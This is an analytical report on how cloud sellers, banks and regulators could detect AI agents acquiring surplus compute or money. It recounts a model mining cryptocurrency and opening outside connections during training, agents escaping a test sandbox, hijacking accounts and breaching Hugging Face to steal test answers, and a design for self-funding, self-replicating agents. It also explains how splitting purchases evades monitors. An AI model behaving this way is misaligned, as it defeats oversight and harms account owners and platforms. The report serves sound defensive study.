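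AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection looks for unusual spending, which should be easy to find in an account that normally costs $15 a month. It works faster if the customer sets it to monitor one service, such as Bedrock, instead of the account's total spending. It still relies on cost data, so Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who publicised the $14,000 bill, treats it and AWS Budgets as a last safety net. He recommends alerts for launches of large machines and rules that block such launches.

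InfoQ advises giving each agent its own AWS account, mainly so that the deployer can block certain machines and models for that agent without affecting anything else. Separate accounts would also show which agent was responsible for a surplus, as separate cards would.

Quotas limit how much a customer can run, or how quickly, and they work without cost data. For example, OpenAI limits requests and tokens per minute for each organisation and model, according to Ansari. To run faster, an agent would need a higher limit, and the request for one would give the provider a convenient opportunity to ask what the extra capacity is for. But a quota that suits a busy company is far too high for a small shop, where an agent can acquire a large surplus without reaching it.

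Most of these tools serve the deployer, who chooses the thresholds and receives the warnings. That is sensible for controlling costs, because the deployer pays the bill and can usually explain it. But a regulator or insurer who hears only from the deployer can't tell whether the deployer set the threshold too high, ignored a warning or falsely said that none came.

An agent with full access to an account, like the one in the DN42 case, may have permission to change the account's alerts as well as its servers. InfoQ recommends that deployers set up the alerts before giving an agent its first credentials. Deployers should also make sure that those credentials don't let the agent change the alerts.

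The provider's own records are stronger evidence because the provider measures the chip-hours itself and customers can do little to change its figures. AWS presumably looked at some of these records before it cut the DN42 operator's bill by more than $4,600. Write-offs like that give a provider some reason to watch for runaway agents, although in most months it earns more when its customers rent more.

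Some existing controls would be useful to outsiders if cloud providers made a modest change and reported refused requests to a regulator or insurer as well as to the account owner. Suppose the shop's owner tells AWS that the agent may run one small server, and AWS blocks anything larger. If the agent then asks for five servers with 48 processors each, AWS has a dated record of the refusal, which is useful evidence in the same way as a refused payment.

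## Linking purchases spread across many sellers and accounts

If AWS refuses to rent the shop's agent five large servers, the agent may find five other companies willing to rent it one each. AWS then has a record of a refusal, and each of the other companies has a record of a modest sale to a new customer. None of them can see that the shop now has five servers it doesn't need. The shop's bank could add up the payments if they all went on one card, though it wouldn't know what the agent bought. If the agent used cards from several banks, no single bank would have the total.

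Buying from many sellers isn't suspicious in itself. Companies often use one cloud provider for their website and another for their AI models, and give each department its own card. Universities' billing arrangements also vary, as members of Internet2, a US university technology consortium, describe on its website. Some universities pay a provider with a single purchase order and divide the cost internally, while others have each account holder billed directly. Indiana University has a reseller bill its users, because billing them itself would raise the price. A monitor would see these legitimate purchases as many small accounts at several companies.

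### What sellers gain by comparing records

Suppose an agent spends $10,000 a day on compute, and every seller has an alert for new customers who spend more than $1,000 a day. A single seller would notice at once. If the agent divides its spending equally among twelve sellers, each sees:

$10,000 ÷ 12 ≈ $833

None of them gets an alert. But if any two compare their records, they find $1,667, which is well over the limit.

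A sharing scheme could therefore work without including every seller. If a quarter of all sellers joined, and the agent chose its twelve without regard to membership, the chance that at least two were members would be:

1 − 0.75¹² − (12 × 0.25 × 0.75¹¹) ≈ 84%

If only a tenth of sellers joined, the chance would be 34%. It might be lower in practice, since customers with the most to hide could choose sellers that had not joined.

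If the sellers applied their $1,000 limit to the combined total, they would flag every firm that spends $600 a day with each of two providers. They would need a spending baseline for the deployer as a whole, which only the deployer could supply at present.

Pooling can also help when every account looks almost normal. Suppose one deployer has 16 accounts, and each is spending 0.75 standard deviations more than usual. Nobody would investigate one such account, since about 23% of normal accounts are at least that high at any time if their spending follows a bell curve. Scoring each account by its number of standard deviations above usual gives a total of 12. If the accounts vary independently, their random variations partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only √16 = 4. The total is therefore 3 standard deviations above normal.

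combined score = (16 × 0.75) ÷ √16 = 12 ÷ 4 = 3

A group of 16 normal accounts would score 3 or more only about once in 740 tries.

This depends heavily on the accounts varying independently. Christmas or a price rise could push up spending on all 16 at once. If every pair of accounts has a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the sum is √(16 + 240*r*):

| Correlation between accounts | Standard deviation of the sum | Combined score |
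|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 1.3 |

Normal accounts would reach a score of 1.3 about one time in ten, so the last row is hardly worth an alert. The sellers could remove some of the shared variation by comparing each account with those of similar customers in the same month.

They also need a reason other than their high scores to group the 16 accounts. Among a million random groups of normal accounts, about 1,350 would score 3 or more by chance.

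### How finance deals with split payments

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers structure their deposits to stay below that amount. According to Egan and Heim, banks largely ignored the reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. It also made customers more evasive. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. (Egan and Heim credit the PATRIOT Act of 2001, but that act extended the existing offence.)

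The ban on structuring gives banks a reason to look for split deposits, but a split deposit is poor evidence of any other crime. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. A restaurant owner, for example, might keep deposits small because the restaurant's insurance covers only $10,000 in cash.

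The ban covers evasion of reports that the law requires, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that splits its server purchases to stay below a seller's own alert limit. Intent would also be hard to prove. An agent with accounts at twelve hosting companies might be avoiding alerts or collecting introductory discounts.

Beneficial-ownership records can connect customers that look unrelated. If twelve companies each rent a server, an accurate register would show that one person owns all twelve. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new US reporting requirement would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. The requirement took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Britain has had a public register since 2016, but for years the authorities did little to verify the entries. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000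 owners whose recorded age was under two. Britain began to require identity verification in November 2025, which should at least remove entries like these.

Banks can also share information about their customers with one another. Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act protects US financial institutions from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Sharing is voluntary, and institutions must register with the Treasury first. A bank that sees several odd transfers to another bank can ask that bank where the money went next.

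There is little public evidence of how many crimes section 314(b) has helped uncover. The case for pooling rests partly on simulations such as Project Aurora, which the Bank for International Settlements published in 2023. It used artificial payment data to compare banks working alone with banks that combined their analysis. The combined approach found up to three times as many laundering schemes and cut false positives by up to 80%. These were the best results, and the data was artificial, so real banks should expect smaller gains. Still, the test suggests that pooling can find more crime and also reduce false alarms, because a payment that looks odd to one bank may make sense when an analyst can see the other side of the transaction.

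Finally, a US bank must pass on the sender's name, address and account number with most bank transfers of $3,000 or more, which allows the receiving bank to connect transfers from different places. This depends on the sending bank being honest. BNP Paribas left the names of sanctioned customers out of payment messages, and in 2014 it pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions and agreed to pay about $8.9 billion.

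International standards exempt card purchases of goods and services from the rules on sender information, as long as the card number accompanies the payment. If an agent rented servers by card, the seller would therefore have the deployer's name only if it asked for it. Even without this exemption, the $833 payments would be below the US threshold.

### Which of these controls exist for compute

| Control in finance | Nearest equivalent for compute | Status in December 2026 |
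|---|---|---|
| Adding up a customer's cash deposits at different branches | "Linked data centers" test | In force for large-scale compute for companies from listed countries |
| Checking who owns a customer | Due diligence on data centres' customers | In force under the same rule |
| Identity checks by intermediaries | Duty on foreign cloud resellers to identify customers | Proposed in 2024, apparently never adopted |
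| Sharing information between banks | Sharing usage totals between providers | Proposed |
| Sender details on transfers | Details of anyone who rents compute from the provider's customer | Proposed |

The November 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips includes a "linked data centers" test. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator must count them together when calculating how much compute it supplies to companies from the listed countries, mainly China.

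Suppose two data centres each supply such companies with 400 Nvidia H100 chips. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, each supplies 6.3 million TPP, roughly half the threshold of 12 million. If the two are linked, the total is 12.6 million and the rule applies.

The test links buildings rather than customers, so twelve unrelated data centres could each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company, for a total of about 76 million TPP, without any of them crossing the threshold. Similarly, a bank adds up a customer's cash deposits at its own branches but not at other banks. The test may change, because the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how the rule adds up compute.

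The same rule comes closest to imposing a duty on resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued it, says it covers "direct or indirect access" to a data centre's compute, so a listed company is still covered if it buys through an intermediary. The rule therefore gives a data centre that sells a lot of capacity to resellers reason to ask who their customers are, but not if the resellers sell only small amounts or sell to an ordinary British shop.

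Chip resellers already have legal duties, which give some idea of how well similar duties would work for compute. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia isn't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells its chips unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller plans to divert them. Warning signs create a duty to ask questions. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but proving what they did may require access to company records abroad. Avellar and Grunewald think it would be infeasible to track every chip through the many small resellers around the world. Compute would be even harder to track, because hours of chip time don't have serial numbers as chips do.

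Egan and Heim proposed that providers investigate sublessors (a customer's own customers, who use the compute it rents) "where relevant", and share information to find buyers who divide their purchases among companies. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald think providers would probably need a shared platform, modelled on section 314(b), to audit effectively how much compute each customer receives. No such platform seems to exist. Ansari notes that software is worse at recognising AI training when a customer distributes it across several providers, so a shared platform might also help providers classify workloads.

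US antitrust law may be an obstacle, because it restricts what competitors can tell one another. Egan and Heim are somewhat encouraged by an earlier statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend similar guidance for compute providers. But the two cases are only partly comparable, because a list of customers and their spending is more commercially sensitive than a description of a computer virus.

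Egan and Heim were less worried about split purchases because they had frontier training in mind. Developers prefer to train on a large, closely connected cluster, and they usually negotiate orders for thousands of chips with a sales team. Egan and Heim therefore expected most customers to be far above or far below the threshold, and suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of it.

An agent trying to run more copies of itself loses little by spreading them across twelve companies, because the copies don't have to exchange data constantly as the chips in a training cluster do. None of the twelve companies would come near a 50% warning. A sharing scheme to detect agents would need much lower thresholds, so it would cover far more innocent customers.

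### Deciding which accounts belong together

Before sellers can add up a customer's spending, they have to establish that two accounts belong to the same customer. Every identifier they might use can miss real links and create false ones:

| Identifier | How it can miss a link | How it can link strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Company or tax number | Small cloud accounts often don't have one on file | Customers of a reseller may all carry the reseller's number |
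| Full card number | The deployer uses several cards, or a token hides the number | A bookkeeper pays for several clients |
| Last four digits of a card | The bank issues a new card | Many cards have the same four digits |
| Email address | The agent uses a new address for each account | A web agency manages several clients' accounts |
| Internet address | The agent moves to another server | Many agents run on the same cloud platform |
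| Agent's signing key | The deployer runs several agents | Copies of a program share a key |

The last four digits of a card number are a particularly weak way to link purchases. There are 10,000 possible endings, so a seller with a million customers will have about 100 whose cards end in any given four digits. If 40% of those also match on the card's brand and country, about 40 candidates remain, and at most a few are likely to be the right customer.

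False links can also form chains. Two companies may share a card because the same bookkeeper pays their bills, and one of them may share an address with a third because both use the same formation agent. Software that accepts every link would treat all three as one customer. If each spends $600 a day, the software would report one customer spending $1,800 a day, and an analyst would have to find out that the companies are unrelated.

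Better identity checks would help more than better software. Egan and Heim's proposed checks include a tax number or equivalent, which would make large customers fairly easy to match, but their scheme wouldn't apply to a small agent. For small accounts, the most promising identifier may be one that the deployer registers for its agent and sellers recognise across payment systems. The know-your-agent schemes could eventually provide this, but sellers couldn't use it to link purchases by an agent that used a different identifier with each of them.

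Sellers don't necessarily have to show each other their customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. It isn't enough for the sellers to exchange scrambled tax numbers using a standard formula. A US employer's tax number has nine digits, so a computer could scramble all one billion possibilities in minutes and look up the answers. One common method uses secret keys instead:

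1. Both sellers turn each customer's tax number into another number, *h*, with the same public formula.
2. Seller A scrambles its list with a secret key, *a*, and seller B scrambles its own with a different key, *b*. They exchange the results.
3. Each scrambles the other's list again with its own key and returns it.
4. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a customer on both lists produces the same final value:

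(*hᵃ*)ᵇ = (*hᵇ*)ᵃ

The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work backwards to *h*. More elaborate versions can add up what the matched customers spend and report only whether the total exceeds a limit. If two sellers saw the total itself, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

These methods protect the privacy of customers whose accounts don't match, but they can't fix poor identifiers. A simple version would treat "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" as different companies, and would match all customers who shared a reseller's tax number. Even when a match is correct, the seller learns that its customer also buys from a competitor. To avoid that, a neutral organisation could run the comparison and tell the sellers only about customers over the limit.

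### Marketplaces, subcontractors and foreign sellers

A model-access marketplace lets a customer use models from many companies through one account. If the marketplace pays the model companies itself, they may see only the marketplace as their customer. When an agent buys from twelve model companies this way, none of them can tell that the purchases are the agent's, but the marketplace has a record of them all because it bills the agent's deployer. The marketplace is therefore the best place to look for a surplus among purchases made through it. It could also give each customer a permanent code and send that code to the model companies, much as a bank passes on a sender's details.

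New payment systems for agents may make their purchases easier or harder to link. Mao and colleagues describe a protocol from the cryptocurrency company OKX in which a broker creates an identifier for each payment, checks the buyer's credentials and reports the payment's status to both sides. A broker that serves many sellers could link an agent's purchases across them. The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe developed with the payments blockchain Tempo, lets an agent set money aside once and then pay in small steps with signed vouchers that don't appear on the blockchain. The seller has the details of these payments, but the public record would show little more than the arrangement's opening and closing.

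Subcontracting can hide which agent a purchase was made for. Suppose a shop's agent pays another agent $300 to make product videos, and the second agent rents a GPU. The cloud provider's customer is the second agent's deployer, whose stated task is making videos, so the rental looks normal. The shop's records show only a payment for videos. If the shop's agent hires twenty such agents, it can use a great deal of compute without renting any itself.

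Some protocols record which agent hired which. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, which Mao and colleagues examine, the two agents sign an agreement, put the payment and the finished work in escrow, and wait for a third agent to evaluate the work. These records may not include what the hired agent bought to do the job. A proposal for a related standard, ERC-8183, also cites more than $3 million in payments between agents without any escrow or verification, though nobody has audited the figure. Investigators could trace compute back to the original client only if each new order down the chain included the client's identity.

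A foreign seller may be outside any scheme the United States sets up. The November rule applies abroad because it covers American chips, even those inside foreign-made servers. That gives the US government influence over large foreign data centres, but not over a small hosting company that rents out ordinary servers.

Finance has built institutions for this problem over decades. Egan and Heim describe the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 and which publishes 40 recommendations on preventing financial crime, and the Egmont Group, through which 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. They propose a similar international body for compute, which would share information about risks and align standards. Until such a body exists, a deployer's bank may hold the only domestic record of a server rented abroad, and that record might show only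 a $60 card payment to an unfamiliar company.

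## Resources taken, earned or owned without a purchase record

Even a $60 payment to an unfamiliar company is a record of a purchase. An agent can also gain computing power, accounts or money without buying anything, so that no bank or seller has a sale to examine. Other records may exist, depending on where the resource came from:

- Compute in the deployer's own account is already on the bill, so only records of what the machines are doing can show that an agent has diverted it.
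- An account that belongs to somebody else produces records in that person's name.
- Money that an agent earns into a cryptocurrency wallet may appear on a public ledger, but without a name.
- Hardware that a deployer already owns leaves outside companies with little more than an old sales receipt.

### A model that mined cryptocurrency during its training

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found ROME, an open-source agent model, diverting compute while they were still training it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team built ROME partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and gets a reward for success. ROME worked in sandboxes, isolated environments where it could run code and use tools.

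Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers where the ROME model was being trained. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for coins. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with its training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and the logs showed that the model had started the actions that caused it.

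ROME used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a remote-access connection from a cloud server to an outside address, which could bypass controls on incoming traffic. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training, but doesn't report how much GPU time the mining used or whether it earned anything. This is good evidence that a model diverted compute without being told to, but not that it was planning to accumulate wealth.

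A bill would probably not have exposed the mining, because a cloud company charges the same for an hour of mining as for an hour of training. If a training run uses 100 GPUs for ten days at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and mining takes 3% of their time, then $1,800 of the $60,000 bill pays for mining.

Normal cost: 100 × 240 hours × $2.50 = $60,000

With mining: $60,000 ÷ 0.97 ≈ $61,900

The run would finish about seven hours late, and nobody would be surprised. *Let It Flow* explains that a few slow attempts at a task can leave many GPUs waiting. If the mining used only idle GPUs, the bill might not change.

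Records of chip activity might have worked better. A classifier that only separates training from everything else would work poorly, because reinforcement learning constantly alternates between running the model and training it. The power probe that can also recognise non-AI computing is more promising, though it was tested on only one chip.

The firewall detected ROME's mining because the mining involved communication with the outside world. The cloud provider therefore noticed it through its security service, not its billing department. The provider, Alibaba Cloud, wasn't an outsider in this case because it is part of Alibaba. The team couldn't tell from Alibaba Cloud's alerts alone whether an intruder or the model was responsible, and needed its own training logs to find out.

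### OpenAI's agents at Modal and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the test answers. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

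In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline:

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through a previously unknown software flaw |
| 9 | Agents run code in a customer's application at Modal Labs, which rents out compute, and start storing files in someone's account at an unnamed service |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
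| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used a language model to sort through security alerts and detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. Its staff then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't yet know whose model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

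OpenAI's agents reached the internet 11 days before the alert on 19 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. Fortune (2026), relaying a Reuters report, put the delay at about a week. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat was contained. OpenAI complained of inaccuracies in that story without specifying them, according to Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters. OpenAI's later timeline supports Reuters on the order of events, since Hugging Face published its disclosure three days before OpenAI's alert.

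Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises earlier warnings that OpenAI had also missed. In May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages on a shared server and using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

OpenAI says the agents accessed four accounts at four outside services during the Hugging Face attack. They used one account to relay traffic and stage files and another to store data. They only looked at the other two. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the agents had exploited a customer's vulnerable code and had not compromised Modal's own platform.

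### Whether billing or account records could have helped

The agents ran on OpenAI's own chips and used other people's accounts. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face describes them buying anything, so payment companies had little chance of noticing.

Modal and its customer had the earliest opportunity outside OpenAI to detect the agents. The agents first ran code in the customer's application about 56 hours before they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server, so a prompt warning might have prevented the worst of the attack. But the customer had left the application open for anyone on the internet to run code, which would have made a few more programs hard to notice. The agents' data transfers might not have cost much. They took one 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face through this application, and sending it on would have cost about 7 cents at an assumed $0.09 per gigabyte. A log of outgoing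 connections would have been more revealing, since the application was suddenly contacting a range of outside services.

At Hugging Face, the agents used real users' credentials, so an investigator relying on account records alone would have blamed the wrong people. On 10 July an agent found 14 working sets of credentials in a public dataset on the platform. Hugging Face could have searched its public files for exposed credentials and cancelled them. It could also have looked for accounts that suddenly became active from the same unfamiliar place. Either check would take little effort, though agents might still have found another way in.

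OpenAI's token records could have shown its staff where to look. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to use the board. But OpenAI had deliberately given the agents generous token allowances, and an honest agent stuck on an impossible task can use as many tokens as a cheating one.

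Account activity logs eventually produced an alert on 19 July, after unusual identity-related requests on OpenAI's internal systems. Later in that episode, the agents created load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account, and a provider can log new resources of this kind within minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. Only OpenAI has those records, so an outside company could not have done the same.

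### An agent that earns its own money

Theft has a victim who may eventually notice, but an agent could also earn what it spends. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an agent that could keep itself going without a human sponsor:

1. It earns money, for example by doing freelance work or trading, and receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet that it controls.
2. It pays for its model, tools and servers.
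3. When it has saved enough, it rents another server and installs a copy of itself, which can earn and copy itself in turn.
4. It changes its methods when prices, rules or defences change.

The agent can support itself if its expected revenue, E[*R*], at least covers its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ model use + tools + cloud services + transaction fees + failed attempts

The copies can survive as a group if new ones appear faster than other people shut them down:

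λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

The second condition shows roughly how quickly monitoring has to work. If each copy takes ten days on average to produce another, the group will shrink only when the average copy lasts less than ten days before somebody closes it. A monthly review of bills would be too slow, and the 11 days that OpenAI needed in July would be too long.

Qu and colleagues argue that such an agent could soon be feasible because most of the parts exist, but they don't build one, and their evidence on earnings is thin. One of their examples is an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that its developer says costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. If the blogging agent could run at that cost, it would have $32 a week left for servers, tools and mistakes. At the $75 a day that Bollinger and colleagues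 estimated for a highly active agent, it would lose $325 a week.

They also cite a 2025 benchmark in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved since, so they would probably do better now. Qu and colleagues accept that nobody has yet built a fully self-sovereign agent, but point out that one would only need to make a profit in a narrow line of work, or some of the time. That is a fair argument that such agents are possible, but it doesn't show they would be common.

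The evidence for the later steps is better. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents software that spends real Bitcoin on commercial servers and starts new copies of itself there. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) report tests in which AI agents copied themselves. According to the latter, an agent acting on its own initiative faces more barriers than one a person releases deliberately, but better small models will probably lower those barriers.

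### What a blockchain shows about a self-funding agent

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is practically the same as acquiring resources, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. On a public blockchain, an observer might see a wallet receive regular income, pay a hosting company, and then send money to a new wallet that starts paying the same company. This would be a plausible sign that an agent had copied itself.

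How much the blockchain reveals would depend on how the copies share their money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the public record could show |
|---|---|
| Each copy has its own wallet | Perhaps one transfer from the original agent to each copy, or no link at all |
| All copies share a wallet | Total income and spending, though not which copy was responsible |
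| Each copy keeps its own wallet and sends part of its surplus to one shared with the developer | Regular transfers that link the copies and lead to the developer's wallet |

Qu and colleagues expect the second and third arrangements to appear earlier, because the developer can profit from them. This would help investigators, since both leave a clearer trail than separate wallets.

A blockchain doesn't show whether a person or a program controls a wallet, or what a payment bought. A freelancer who pays for servers in cryptocurrency and helps a relative start a similar business could produce the same pattern of payments as an AI agent. A hosting company may also give each customer a new payment address, and some cryptocurrencies hide who paid whom. The best evidence would be the hosting company's record linking a payment to a particular server. An agent can earn money without leaving a purchase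 record, but it usually creates one when it spends the money on compute.

### Chips in a back room

An agent that runs on its deployer's own chips doesn't create even that record. Suppose the shop's owner has a gaming computer and lets the agent run a small open-weight model on it. The retailer has a receipt for the computer, perhaps several years old, but no cloud company has any record.

The electricity supplier might see a change in usage, but only from larger equipment. A gaming GPU drawing 450 watts all day uses about 11 kilowatt-hours, which could easily go unnoticed on a shop's bill. Eight H100 chips at 700 watts each would use about 134 kilowatt-hours a day, more than four average American homes use. The supplier could detect that increase, but couldn't tell from the total whether it came from AI chips or other equipment, such as a bread oven.

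*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what would happen if the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model became public. It argues that frontier models are small enough that one could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors. Stopping people from using the model might then be effectively impossible. Purchase records would help little if the cluster's owners had bought their chips before the release.

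### How much compute a rogue agent could get

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analysed whether rogue agents could obtain large amounts of compute and found no decisive barrier. Critics reply that fraud and theft may be hard to stop, but stopping agents from paying for compute is comparatively easy. An agent with more copies also does more that others can notice. And if governments could agree to slow AI development, they could probably also agree to restrict rogue agents' access to chips.

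People who disagree with the critics argue that plenty of chips are outside the large cloud companies and that some sellers ask for very little identification. They add that rogue agents could operate in many small groups, so closing one would not stop the others. But even they tend to doubt that rogue agents could get as much compute as a leading AI company, so much of the disagreement is about smaller operations.

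A single copy of a large model gives a sense of what "smaller" means. Assume that the model needs 5 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes:

5,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 63 chips

63 × 24 hours × $2.50 ≈ $3,800 a day

That is about 130 times what the blogging agent earned per day, though it isn't the cost per agent, because the same 63 chips could run many agents at once. A provider would certainly have a record of such a customer, but 63 chips are less than a tenth of the November 2026 export rule's threshold. The critics are right that sellers could stop this purchase, but US law doesn't generally require them to find out what the customer is doing.

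Recent evidence for METR's conclusion is strongest at small scale. Software has bought servers with Bitcoin, and ROME and OpenAI's agents gained resources without paying. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

Critics can still point out that there is no public example of an agent paying for a large amount of compute from its own earnings. OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's chips, so its staff could stop them by shutting down the test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and found that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but that these would not be robust against an active effort to shut them down. In a video about the report, Wiblin says an agent might seek extra compute because companies train models to solve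 problems by whatever means they can find.

That assessment predates the July incident, and an AI company can search its own machines much more easily than a government can search thousands of small hosting companies. The critics' case is strongest for large purchases from known suppliers. It is weaker for stolen accounts and private hardware, where the companies best placed to notice would be using different records:

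| How the agent gets the resource | Who might notice | Record they would use |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts compute in its deployer's account | Cloud provider or deployer | Firewall alerts, chip activity and the agent's own logs |
| Uses someone else's account | Account owner or platform | Sign-ins, unusual requests and unexpected charges |
| Takes over another customer's application | That customer or its hosting company | Programs running and outgoing connections |
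| Earns money into a wallet | Whoever pays the agent, or a blockchain analyst | Payment details and public transfers |
| Buys servers with cryptocurrency | Hosting company | Order, payment address and server use |
| Runs on privately owned chips | Chip seller, or electricity or internet supplier | Original sale, power use or network traffic |

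## Judging an alert: false alarms, base rates and innocent explanations

Any of these records could set off an alert, and somebody then has to decide whether to believe it. If agents that acquire too much are rare, most alerts from even a good detector will be false alarms.

### The arithmetic of a rare problem

Suppose suppliers monitor 1,000,000 agent accounts, and 100 of them are acquiring more than their tasks need. A test catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (All these figures are invented.)

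True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90

False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of alerts that are right: 90 ÷ 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of accounts that have the problem, which here is 1 in 10,000. INFORMS (2025), a professional society for operations research, warns money-laundering investigators not to neglect the base rate. In its example, a medical test is 99% accurate for a disease that 1% of people have, and a positive result is right only half the time.

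A test can still be useful when only 0.9% of its alerts are correct. If each alert takes an assumed half an hour to review, analysts would need about 5,000 hours to review them all, or 56 hours for each real case. That effort might be worthwhile to find an agent copying itself across servers, but not to find one with a spare domain name. Closing every flagged account without review would be much worse, because it would cut off 111 innocent customers for each account correctly closed.

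A second test of the same quality helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If suppliers look only at accounts that both tests flag, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones remain, so about 45% of the alerts are correct.

Real signals are seldom independent, because one event can set off several of them. A shop that wins a big new customer may spend more, try a new supplier and reserve a server in the same week. The table shows what happens if the second test repeats more of the first test's mistakes, while still confirming 81 real cases:

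| Share of false alerts that the second test repeats | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2.6% |

Spending and chip-hours are a poor pair of signals because they largely measure the same thing. Spending and the agent's own activity log would be a better pair.

Acting whenever any one test raises an alert increases false alarms. Srivastava and Paul found that seven fraud detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest traffic, would together send 47% of it for review. Fully independent detectors would send 52%. They avoided this by setting a single threshold for the combined score.

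Nobody knows the real base rate for agents. One interviewee told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this makes no difference to stopping the attack. If 10,000 of the million accounts were acquiring too much, instead of 100, 48% of the same test's alerts would be correct.

### False alarms at banks

Banks have much more experience with false alarms, but they use "false positive rate" differently from statisticians. MemberCheck, a compliance software company, defines it as the share of alerts that investigators clear, which is 99% for the test above. Statisticians define it as the share of innocent accounts that the test flags, which is 1%.

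The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large US banks for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. If both rates applied everywhere, about one alert in 600 would have led to an inquiry. This estimate is rough because a report can cover several alerts and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The institute also wants the government to change the rules, which it calls outdated.

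In the Netherlands, banks and other firms report "unusual" transactions to a government unit, FIU-the Netherlands. The unit declares a transaction suspicious if its analysis finds enough investigative interest or a clear link to crime (FIU-the Netherlands, *Annual report 2025*, 2026). According to its *Annual review 2024*, it received almost 3.5 million reports that year, up from more than 2 million in 2023. But the number of transactions it declared suspicious fell from 180,578 to 118,408. The latter figure equals about 3.4% of the 2024 reports. For 2025, *What financial crime as an ecosystem means for compliance* (van Raak, 2026) gives three million reports and more than 92,000 suspicious transactions, about 3%.

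A fall like this can happen without the reports getting worse. Germany's equivalent unit passed 24% fewer analyses to other authorities in 2025 and said it was concentrating on higher-risk cases, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*. The police agency Europol found that authorities investigated only one in ten of the almost one million reports that banks across Europe made in 2014, according to a Reuters story in Hürriyet Daily News, *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs*.

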